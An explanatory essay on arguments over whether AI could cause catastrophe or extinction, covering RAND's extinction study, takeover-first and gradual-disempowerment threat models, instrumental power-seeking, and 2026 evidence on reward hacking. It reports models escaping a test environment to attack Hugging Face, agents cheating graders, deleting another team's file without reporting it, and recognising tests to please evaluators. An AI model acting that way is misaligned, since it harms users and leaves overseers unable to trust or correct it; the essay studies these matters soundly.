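# Whether AI could cause a catastrophe: the case that it is implausible, and the replies

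## What is claimed and what is answered

Artificial intelligence researchers have argued for years over whether the systems they build could do as much harm as a pandemic or a war, or even cause human extinction. Those who think so usually worry that people could use a powerful system as a weapon or lose control of one. Many others, including computer scientists and government officials, find the idea far-fetched. The argument stayed mostly among specialists until September 2026, when a resignation at the AI company Anthropic brought it to a mass audience.

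### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported his central claim that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning systems much more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

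Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, counted over 150 million views of Coxon's post within two days. Little in it was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, left Google in 2023 to give much the same warning, and that a nearly identical resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike drew 6.1 million views in 2024. Lichtenberg attributes the reaction to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

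Critics responded quickly and often scornfully. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argued that the companies have no idea how to build the machines they fear. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, called the warning a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

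Some of the criticism concerned Coxon and the companies more than AI. Forlini objected that the post named no project to shut down, produced no documents and proposed no law. Others suspected the companies of advertising their products' power ahead of selling shares to the public. Coxon answered that he had left two months before his own equity would have vested. Forlini's complaint that the post was vague is fair, and readers outside the companies could not check what Coxon said about private conversations. But whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends on what AI systems and their users can do, and knowing anyone's motives would not settle that.

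### Extinction, catastrophe and existential risk

Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted the sentence only as far as "extinction". Leaving out the bracket changes the claim from one that includes outcomes many people would survive to one only about everyone dying.

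*Extinction* is the death of every human being. A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of very many deaths, or the collapse of essential services across at least one country; it need not kill everyone. *Existential risk* is the risk of extinction or of ruin from which humanity cannot recover.

Researchers define catastrophic and existential risk differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophe at about a tenth of the world's population affected, or some 800 million people, and treats existential risk as a separate category, reserved for events from which humanity never recovers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes: recoverable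 disruption or catastrophe, irreversible collapse of civilization, permanent disempowerment of humans, and extinction. These outcomes cannot be ranked by death count, because people could permanently lose control of their future without mass deaths.

Much of the public argument confuses the claim that AI cannot kill us all with the claim that it cannot do great harm. An exchange among Newport's readers is typical. One complained that nobody ever explains how AI would kill everyone. He or she conceded that an AI able to launch the world's nuclear weapons would be "a different story", but added that even this would not wipe out all of humanity. Another reader answered that an AI could hack the electricity, water and telecommunications that people rely on, and that most people would starve within months. The two do not contradict each other, because the second reader describes a catastrophe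 that falls short of the extinction the first denies.

Readers can misread careful critics in the same way. Marcus told Business Insider that cyberattacks and disinformation were serious risks, but that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. A reader who remembers only the second half may wrongly conclude that he was dismissing the risk of cyberattacks too.

The confusion is harder to spot with existential risk. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" then (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Pointing out that some people would survive refutes a prediction of extinction, but it doesn't address the permanent loss of control, which would count as existential on its own.

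### Where the harm comes from

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. *Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of something its developers and users did not intend. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes both as paths to "doom". That word also covers outcomes from the collapse of civilization to extinction, so two people can use it and disagree about both the cause and the result.

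A reader commenting on Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* asked whether we can't just unplug the AI. The question is reasonable for a system that acts against its operator's wishes, but it doesn't address misuse, where the operator is the attacker and doesn't want to shut the system down.

A convenient example of misalignment comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of them broke out of the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, sees such episodes as systems attempting an assigned task with skills nobody knew they had. Loosely speaking, he says, they "are doing what we told them to do". A reader objected that this is not very reassuring, since real instructions will sometimes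 be mistaken or malicious. Lambert may well be right that the models did not rebel, but misalignment doesn't require malice. A system is misaligned if it pursues an assigned goal by means its owners would have forbidden. People who deny that machines have malice often overlook this and suppose they have answered the concern about misalignment.

*Superintelligence* means a system far better than humans at almost every intellectual task. Newport does not believe that current methods lead there, and yet writes that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm". To cite the disbelief as a case against all danger from AI would turn Newport's position upside down. (It would also overstate things to enlist Newport among the alarmed: the near-term harm he expects is "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".)

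An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. The objection that the company would simply switch a dangerous system off applies only to models on the company's own servers, because nobody can recall a copy that a stranger has downloaded. Axios mentions open-weight models as a possible opening for bad actors. Lambert still supports them because organizations need them to strengthen their defences, but he expects severe restrictions if anyone uses one for a deliberate attack like the one on Hugging Face.

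### What AI systems can do as of December 2026

Older objections often assumed that capable machines were far off. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many of them, including the claims that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away, that worrying about it is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and that doing safety research now is like trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

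The systems of December 2026, by contrast, work as agents, taking one step after another towards a goal and using software tools. Newport notes that developers sometimes leave them running for days without supervision. Millions of programmers use them to write and debug code. They outperform people in parts of mathematics, and OpenAI's models have produced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Current systems can also break into real companies' computer systems with no human directing the attack.

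The objection that AI is too weak to attack anything no longer holds. Other objections remain, and they come from people who know these systems well. Lambert calls AI's abilities "jagged", meaning superhuman at mathematics and software but badly limited in intuition and creativity, and expects them to stay that way even as AI helps to build its successors. Escaping human control altogether is also a much larger step than breaking into a company. According to Axios, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. They made that judgement in February, before the attack on Hugging Face.

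### Three objections

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy distinguish denial, which dismisses the danger outright, from scepticism, which accepts some danger but doubts its extent. Their survey aims to expose both as mistaken thinking, so it isn't neutral, but the distinction is useful. Marcus, Newport and Lambert are all sceptics in this sense, though they doubt different things. Three separate objections recur in what they and others wrote in September.

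One claim is that AI could not kill everyone. Marcus says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent machine with a motive would manage to kill every human. Lambert thinks extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but that AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or biological threats are worth debating.

Another claim is that AI would not try to cause a catastrophe, or that people would stop it if it did. Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world or will soon. Newport attributes the danger to a narrow kind of agent that developers equip with hacking tools, strip of its safety limits and leave running unsupervised for days. On this view, the remedy is to stop building such agents, which Newport thinks the companies could do with almost no loss of revenue.

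The remaining objection is that ordinary institutions can be trusted to deal with AI. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws and regulations, with modifications, are adequate for any threat from AI, and claims support from President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan's support is weaker than Lind suggests. The post that Lind quotes says that the law contains no exemption for AI, but also that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts" alongside enforcing it. Michael, at the Pentagon, trusted the free market, collaboration within the industry and engagement with government.

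### The reply

People who favour preparing for catastrophe need not claim that one is likely. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Some large harms from AI are foreseeable, above all harms from misuse.
2. Preparation would avoid a good part of them.
3. Their probability is not negligible.
4. Preparation costs less than the harm it saves.
5. So societies should prepare before anyone builds more capable systems.

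This list does not mention extinction. The objection that AI could not cause it therefore counts against premise 1 only if it is broadened to say that AI could not cause large harm of any kind. Most of the critics who argue hardest that AI could not cause extinction do not make that broader claim. Newport comes closest, but he still expects mayhem short of catastrophe, so the dispute with him is over what counts as "large".

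The objection that AI would not try to cause a catastrophe, or would be stopped, targets premise 3. If it succeeds, it lowers the probability of harm from misalignment, but it lowers the probability of misuse much less, because there a person supplies the motive. Premise 3 also does not depend on the figures that made headlines in September. Hubinger's 10% is a guess about the death of everyone, and Hinton, who has put the chance of disaster between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anybody who offers such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Someone can reject all of these figures and still think a crippling attack on a power grid is likely enough to plan for. The relevant measure is then expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

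Lind's confidence in existing law counts against premises 2 and 4. If courts, police and regulators would contain most of the damage anyway, further preparation would prevent little additional damage and be poor value. But Lind allows for "modifications", and modifying the law in advance is a way of preparing, so the disagreement is partly about how much the law needs to change.

Some of those alarmed about AI doubt premise 2 as well. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which gives little reason to think that preparation would work against that danger. The premise looks stronger for nearer harms, which even Newport calls "entirely avoidable". Forlini asked what anyone is supposed to do, and *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) lists the main options: slow development down, regulate it, or restrict what AI systems can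 reach and do. Each meets resistance. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, Washington has not agreed how far rules should go, and users want agents with more access to their files and email.

Finally, premises 1 to 4 support preparing, but they do not support the conclusion's claim that it has to happen *before* more capable systems arrive. That claim also requires that developing a working defence will take longer than the warning people will get. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. The comparison assumes that the extinguisher cannot arrive in time, which may be false for some defences against AI.

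## The view that AI could not kill everyone

The case that AI could not kill everyone starts from the difficulty of reaching the last survivors. It does not require AI to be weak or well-meaning. More than eight billion people live on Earth, in almost every climate, and an attacker would have to kill all of them to cause extinction. The last few thousand would be the hardest to reach, because they would already live far from everyone else or would have had time to hide.

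### What RAND found

The most detailed version comes from RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. In May 2025 its researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and admits to finding pandemics and nuclear war more tangible worries than AI, gave a personal account of it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

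The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", then tried to refute this. They took three dangers commonly regarded as existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and worked out how an AI might use each one to kill everybody. They did not ask whether an AI would want to, and they did not count any outcome with survivors as extinction, even if civilization collapsed.

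The RAND team found that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI could somehow launch all of the little over 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. People live too far apart for the blasts to reach everyone, and the fallout would not cover all the world's farmland. Smoke from the fires would block sunlight and cool the planet, but even strikes on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. This last comparison is less conclusive than the other points, because nobody knows how much ash humans could survive. Some people would probably live through the war and could rebuild the population. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes firmer wording from the study, in which the researchers "could find no plausible way" for AI to get past the existing constraints.

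Disease came closer to being a way to kill everyone. But a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To bring eight billion people down to 5,000, a disease would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million people. The main obstacle is that remote communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so an AI would need some other way to kill them. The researchers could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, and they could not rule it out.

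Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move, to the poles if they had to. But certain industrial greenhouse gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries or longer. Enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear what AI would contribute to it.

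In Vermeer's summary, killing everyone would be very hard, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility". Of the three scenarios, one supported the hypothesis, one was inconclusive and one went against it.

The scenarios also look more dangerous together than separately. According to The Sociable, the researchers accept that a capable attacker might combine methods, so that no single one had to reach everybody. They also point out that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so a catastrophe could lead to extinction long after the attack. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, gives some reason to take that seriously, noting that the Earth has been through cataclysms that might have wiped out humans had they happened now.

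### The four capabilities

From the three scenarios RAND drew up a list of what an AI would need:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching weapons or making chemicals;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that some help and the rest don't notice in time;
4. the ability to keep operating with no people to maintain it.

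The team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. The fourth is the clearest obstacle for current systems. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people supply all of these. An AI that started a lethal pandemic would therefore lose the people it depends on, and the infrastructure it runs on "would almost certainly shut down" before it could hunt for survivors. It would first need generally capable robots to do those people's work.

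None of this permanently rules out extinction, because developers could build what AI now lacks. In Scientific American, Vermeer concedes that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". Developers are already trying to make their systems more autonomous, and have found that some can scheme and deceive.

The four capabilities probably aren't independent. An AI that was good at deceiving people would find it easier to get control of factories, and control of factories would make it easier to build robots. If the capabilities were independent and an AI had a one in ten chance of acquiring each, its chance of acquiring all four would be one in 10,000. If the first had a one in ten chance and each of the others had a one in two chance once the previous one was in place, the chance of acquiring all four would be one in 80. These numbers are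 only illustrations. RAND gives no such estimate, and Vermeer doubts that estimates of this kind are much use for policy.

### Intelligence is not power

In a September 2026 reply to Coxon, Marcus argued that nobody has explained how machines would kill everyone, even granting that they are superintelligent, want to take over the world and cannot be unplugged. He accuses the people who predict extinction of underestimating humanity and of knowing nothing about how war works, although they are in effect predicting a war between humans and machines.

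The best attempt Marcus has seen is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets out the book's three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this is doomed. Marcus finds the passages on how the killing would happen unconvincing. A Lawfare review lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

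Josh Marshall argues in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* that the gap exists because most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. That is a fair reason to discount their confidence but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, since RAND's researchers study national security threats professionally and still could not rule out extinction.

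Marcus, too, is less absolute than his headline. He denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030 but presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually. In another post that week, which Marshall quotes, he complained that Coxon exaggerated "what AI is likely to do anytime soon". The demand for a workable route to killing everyone applies at any date, but it will be easier to meet if machines come to run more factories and laboratories than they do now.

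Marcus's argument rests on a broader claim that intelligence alone does not give anyone power over the physical world. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. In a discussion among its readers, Understanding AI uses the word "perspiration" for physical experiments and other interactions with the material world, and gives the design of a new rocket as an example. A million AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do the calculations quickly, but somebody would still have to make the parts, fire the engine and see what broke.

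Suppose a project takes ten years, six spent thinking and four spent building and testing. Thinking a hundred times faster would cut the six years to about three weeks, but the four years would remain, so the whole project would go only about two and a half times faster. A better thinker might also need fewer tests, which would shorten the four years, but it would still need some when nobody yet knows how the materials behave.

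People who think intelligence does bring power often compare humans with chimpanzees. We are cleverer than they are, and their survival now depends on us. But humans were about as clever as they are today for a very long time before they had much power. They gained it by accumulating tools and knowledge over many generations. The comparison therefore supports the sceptics more than it first appears to, but only partly, because an AI would start with much of what humanity has written down.

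An AI could also recruit people. One participant in the newsletter's discussion argues that an AI with any use for money and power could get some, "paying or persuading people to be its hands as needed". This is a good answer to the objection that an AI has no body, but it only partly answers RAND, because an AI that relies on people to act for it has to keep them alive. Recruiting people therefore makes it easier for an AI to seize power than to cause extinction.

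Understanding AI concludes that humans should stay firmly in control of the physical world, for example by protecting power plants and factories from hacking, and calls this view "physicalism". If that is right, an AI's lack of physical power depends partly on what people choose to connect it to, so anyone who relies on the argument has a reason to support such precautions.

### If control comes first

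RAND had asked whether an AI could kill everyone directly. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that warns the public about such dangers, replied that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. People who take over a territory seldom begin by killing all its inhabitants. When German bombers attacked Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then use any means to cause extinction and take as long as it needed.

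This reply weakens several of the obstacles RAND describes. Isolated communities that can hold out for a season might not last a century. An AI that nobody could resist would not need to hide its actions, and it could have people build the robots that would later replace them.

Even the first capability on RAND's list, the objective of causing extinction, might become unnecessary. The researchers argue that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, in the greenhouse gas case partly because anyone producing the gases on that scale would have to hide it from people who would otherwise step in. If nobody could step in, an AI that was indifferent to human life might ruin the climate in pursuit of something else and cause extinction as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that extinction would happen in this way, as a side effect of an AI's other goals.

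The Rotterdam example is less convincing than the reply it is meant to support. Germany had already invaded with an army, and the Dutch surrendered to that army and to the threat of more bombing. The low death toll shows that Germany had to use only a little of its strength, but not that it could have won if it had only that much. An AI would first have to acquire comparable strength against the opposition of the whole world, much of which went on fighting Germany after the Netherlands surrendered. The reply thus assumes much of what the sceptics about intelligence and power deny.

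AI systems may also be able to gain control more slowly, without an army. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* includes a gradual version of the argument it criticizes, in which superhuman systems accumulate power and resources because their intelligence gives them better access to both. Moon, who co-wrote RAND's extinction study, has since worked with Benjamin Boudreaux on a mathematical model of a similar process. They describe the process in terms of *agency*, people's capacity to set and pursue their own goals.

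In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes a model that starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, and adds AI systems to the groups. In the model, people can lose agency in three ways. Organizations may automate them out of a decision, AI systems may in effect become voting members, or an AI without a vote may select the options that people see, which is the hardest to notice. Each step may be reasonable, but together they could leave no human deciding anything.

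Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might not recover control after losing it. The AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be costly. The model could be used to track such a loss, but it does not show that one is likely or imply that the systems would then kill anybody.

Still, an AI would need less capability to take control than to cause extinction. According to Axios, to do so it would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This list omits the fourth item on RAND's list, the ability to survive without human maintainers, because an AI that rules people can keep them working.

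RAND chose to study direct methods of killing, so it is fair to defend the study by objecting that the Observatory judges it on a broader question. But that defence doesn't help someone who wants to know whether AI could cause extinction by any route.

### When nobody can think of a method

The other common reply is that a superintelligence would find methods people cannot imagine. RAND examined three methods and gave no reason why a far better planner would use only those. Another RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility nobody has examined looks strange, so people judge it unlikely and don't examine it.

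Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that history is full of ignored warnings, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but also of predicted disasters that never came. Thomas Malthus expected population growth to end in ruin, and Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. A failed prediction is a reason to trust the forecaster less, but it is little evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

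The better the search for a method, the more its failure should reassure us. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a workable method exists, and let *d* be the chance that the search would find a method if one exists. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that one exists falls to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Starting from 50%, it falls to about 9% if *d* is 90%, but only to about 47% if *d* is 10%.

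RAND's search was fairly good where the relevant science is familiar, because the number of warheads and the distances between settlements do not depend on how intelligent the planner is. It was much less informative about methods that require discoveries nobody has made. But the people who fear such methods have no evidence for a high *p* either. They should at least be able to say which physical limit an unknown method would escape, even if they cannot say how.

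They can also commit themselves to signs that would change their minds, since otherwise no evidence could count against an appeal to unimaginable methods. Pavel and colleagues describe assumption-based planning, in which analysts list the assumptions behind a plan and choose signposts that would show an assumption beginning to fail. RAND's four capabilities would make reasonable signposts. If robots start to run power stations and repair data centres with no people on site, someone who relies on the need for human maintainers should become more worried. Someone who expects a superintelligence to manage without people should become less worried the longer such robots fail to appear.

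### Harm short of extinction

The physical argument is strong against the claim that an AI which still depends on human workers could kill everyone directly. It is weaker against an AI that has already taken control, and it does little to rebut the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. RAND's researchers deliberately excluded catastrophes short of extinction. Their study counts a disease with 800,000 survivors as a failure to cause extinction, though it would kill about eight billion people. Vermeer says that a nuclear war started by AI "would be cataclysmic".

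The study describes how such a war might begin. According to The Sociable, a government might deliberately bring AI into its decisions about nuclear weapons, an AI might mislead leaders with propaganda or falsified data, or it might gain unauthorized control of the systems involved. Marcus has described a scenario close to the second, in which people use AI to manipulate markets, a country wrongly blames Russia, and the dispute escalates into nuclear war (Taipei Times, 2023). "Extinction? I don't know," he added.

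The attacker could also be a person. Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. He thinks the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give whoever has it, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily. A person could supply the motive on RAND's list, and not everyone helping would have to know the purpose.

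Vermeer himself says "it is not absurd to say" that AI could one day kill us all. He rejects shutting down AI development but recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. He also favours research on AI safety, and thinks even people who do not believe in the risk of extinction have reason to support it, because it would also reduce lesser harms that he considers more certain.

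## The view that AI would not seek harm, or that people would stop it in time

RAND's list of what an AI would need to kill everyone begins with the objective of doing so. Many critics doubt that any machine would develop that objective. They add that if one did, people would have several chances to stop it before it could act.

### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence alone would not give an AI a motive to do harm. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so the goal has to come from elsewhere. In humans it came from natural selection, a competitive process that left our reasoning bundled with urges to dominate rivals and accumulate resources. A machine designed by engineers has no such history.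 In a longer version of the argument, Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, Pinker compares fearing an AI takeover to worrying that jet planes, which already outfly eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun also argued, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that intelligence does not by itself produce an urge to dominate. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because they compete for mates. If intelligence produced the urge, the females should show it too. Zador and LeCun conclude that an AI would not want to take over the world, though they think people will almost certainly turn AI into a weapon, which could happen without the AI having any motive of its own.

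This reasoning is a strong objection to the idea that a machine would seek power just because it became intelligent. It gives less reason to think an intelligent machine would be harmless, because if intelligence doesn't give a machine goals, it doesn't give it good goals either.

Some critics think an AI's intelligence would keep it from seeking harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, expected a superintelligent system to care about human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong. Pinker makes a similar argument about a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips turns everything, including people, into paper clips. He replies that the story requires an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to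 see what its makers meant, even though working out what somebody means is part of being intelligent.

Pinker is probably right that a very capable system would understand the request. But a system could understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist often understands a victim's wishes very well without sharing them. Pinker's distinction between thinking and wanting therefore counts against both Mitchell's expectation and Pinker's own use of the paper clip example.

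### Power as a means

A system could also seek power without any urge for it. Swoboda and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *final goals*, which a system ultimately aims at, from *instrumental goals*, which it pursues only because they help with something else. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. They include staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's goals from being changed. An AI cannot finish its task if it stops running, so it has some reason to keep running whatever the task is.

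The danger arises when developers give a system a goal that leaves out something they care about, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. When they notice the mistake and try to correct the system or switch it off, they interfere with its original goal. An AI could resist for that reason alone, without any survival instinct, so the absence of one, on which Zador and LeCun rely, does not rule out the danger.

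Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts list of counterarguments, doubts that useful systems must be goal-directed in the way the argument requires. The worrying kind of system is a *utility maximizer*, which gives every outcome a number and always takes the action with the highest expected number. It has some reason to control anything that could raise that number. No physical machine can do the calculation in full, so real systems only approximate it, some far more closely than others. Grace imagines a series of thermostats. The simplest turns the heating on and off, a better one also controls the windows, and the last builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees.

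Grace thinks the most profitable systems may be far from that end. Employers tend to prefer staff who follow rules predictably over staff who advance the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. An AI that tries to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast very well without ever considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains, because it never learned to act that way.

There are two further reasons to doubt that a goal-directed system would seek power. First, many goals are short-term. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon gathering resources. Second, taking over the world would require so much effort that it may be a poor way to achieve a goal. Grace says she would like some good romance, and that ruling the universe might help a little, but that it would be an absurd way to pursue it. An AI told to raise Amazon's market share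 may likewise do best by selling people a lot of things.

Grace also points out that much the same argument could prove that corporations will destroy us. They pursue goals that differ from ours, they seek power, and they can do things that no individual can. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. One could answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate. Grace accepts that such differences may exist, but says the argument about AI then has to include them and show that they matter.

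Some of these doubts have held up better than others. In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output, like the image generators of the time, and developers could easily leave goals out. Developers now instead sell agents that work towards a goal for days. That doesn't make the agents utility maximizers, so her doubt about the far end of the scale still stands. The point about the difficulty of a takeover is sound for current systems but weakens as systems become more capable, because a takeover that is hopeless for a weak system might be easy for a strong one. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but she could not see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

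Pinker's appeal to natural selection depends on AI systems not evolving. Three biologists and AI scholars warned of "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes the warning and answers that AI wants "nothing much". The disagreement would matter most if people let systems copy and alter themselves with little supervision. The variants that spread best would then become common, even if no one had designed them to spread.

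### Conduct that nobody intended

Researchers can at least observe whether current systems do things that nobody asked for. Most of the evidence concerns *reward hacking*, in which a system finds a way to score well on a task without doing it properly.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a reward-hacking test that measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Of Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate in the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

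Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report. The agent did harm its users had not asked for, as a means to the goal they had given it, even though the deletion was not a bid for power.

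Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs of hacking exercises, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute believes how often a model cheats depends heavily on training methods "and not just raw capability". The gap between Google's models fits that explanation. So Pinker seems to be right that intelligence by itself doesn't produce bad conduct, since some of the most capable models cheat least. But the finding is less reassuring about design, because developers did not set out to make models that cheat.

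*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies one way this can happen. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what the grader rewards rather than what its developers intend. As long as the two coincide, nobody can tell from its behaviour which it has learned.

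To separate them, the researchers took two copies of the same model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. They repeated the experiment with snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run.

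| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Sometimes the model acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and still followed the grader. In those cases it understood what its developers preferred but did something else, a possibility that Mitchell's expectation doesn't account for.

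These snapshots had no safety training, and the trend was uneven across tasks, so the figures do not describe the models that customers use. But they weaken the contrast between evolved animals and designed machines. Developers run a process that keeps whatever scores well, rather than specifying a model's motives directly. Natural selection is a similar process with a different measure of success. Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recognize such experiments as tests and choose the answer they expect the evaluators to want. So a low cheating rate, though good news, is weaker evidence of how a model behaves when it doesn't expect to be graded.

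Groups of agents may behave worse than single ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

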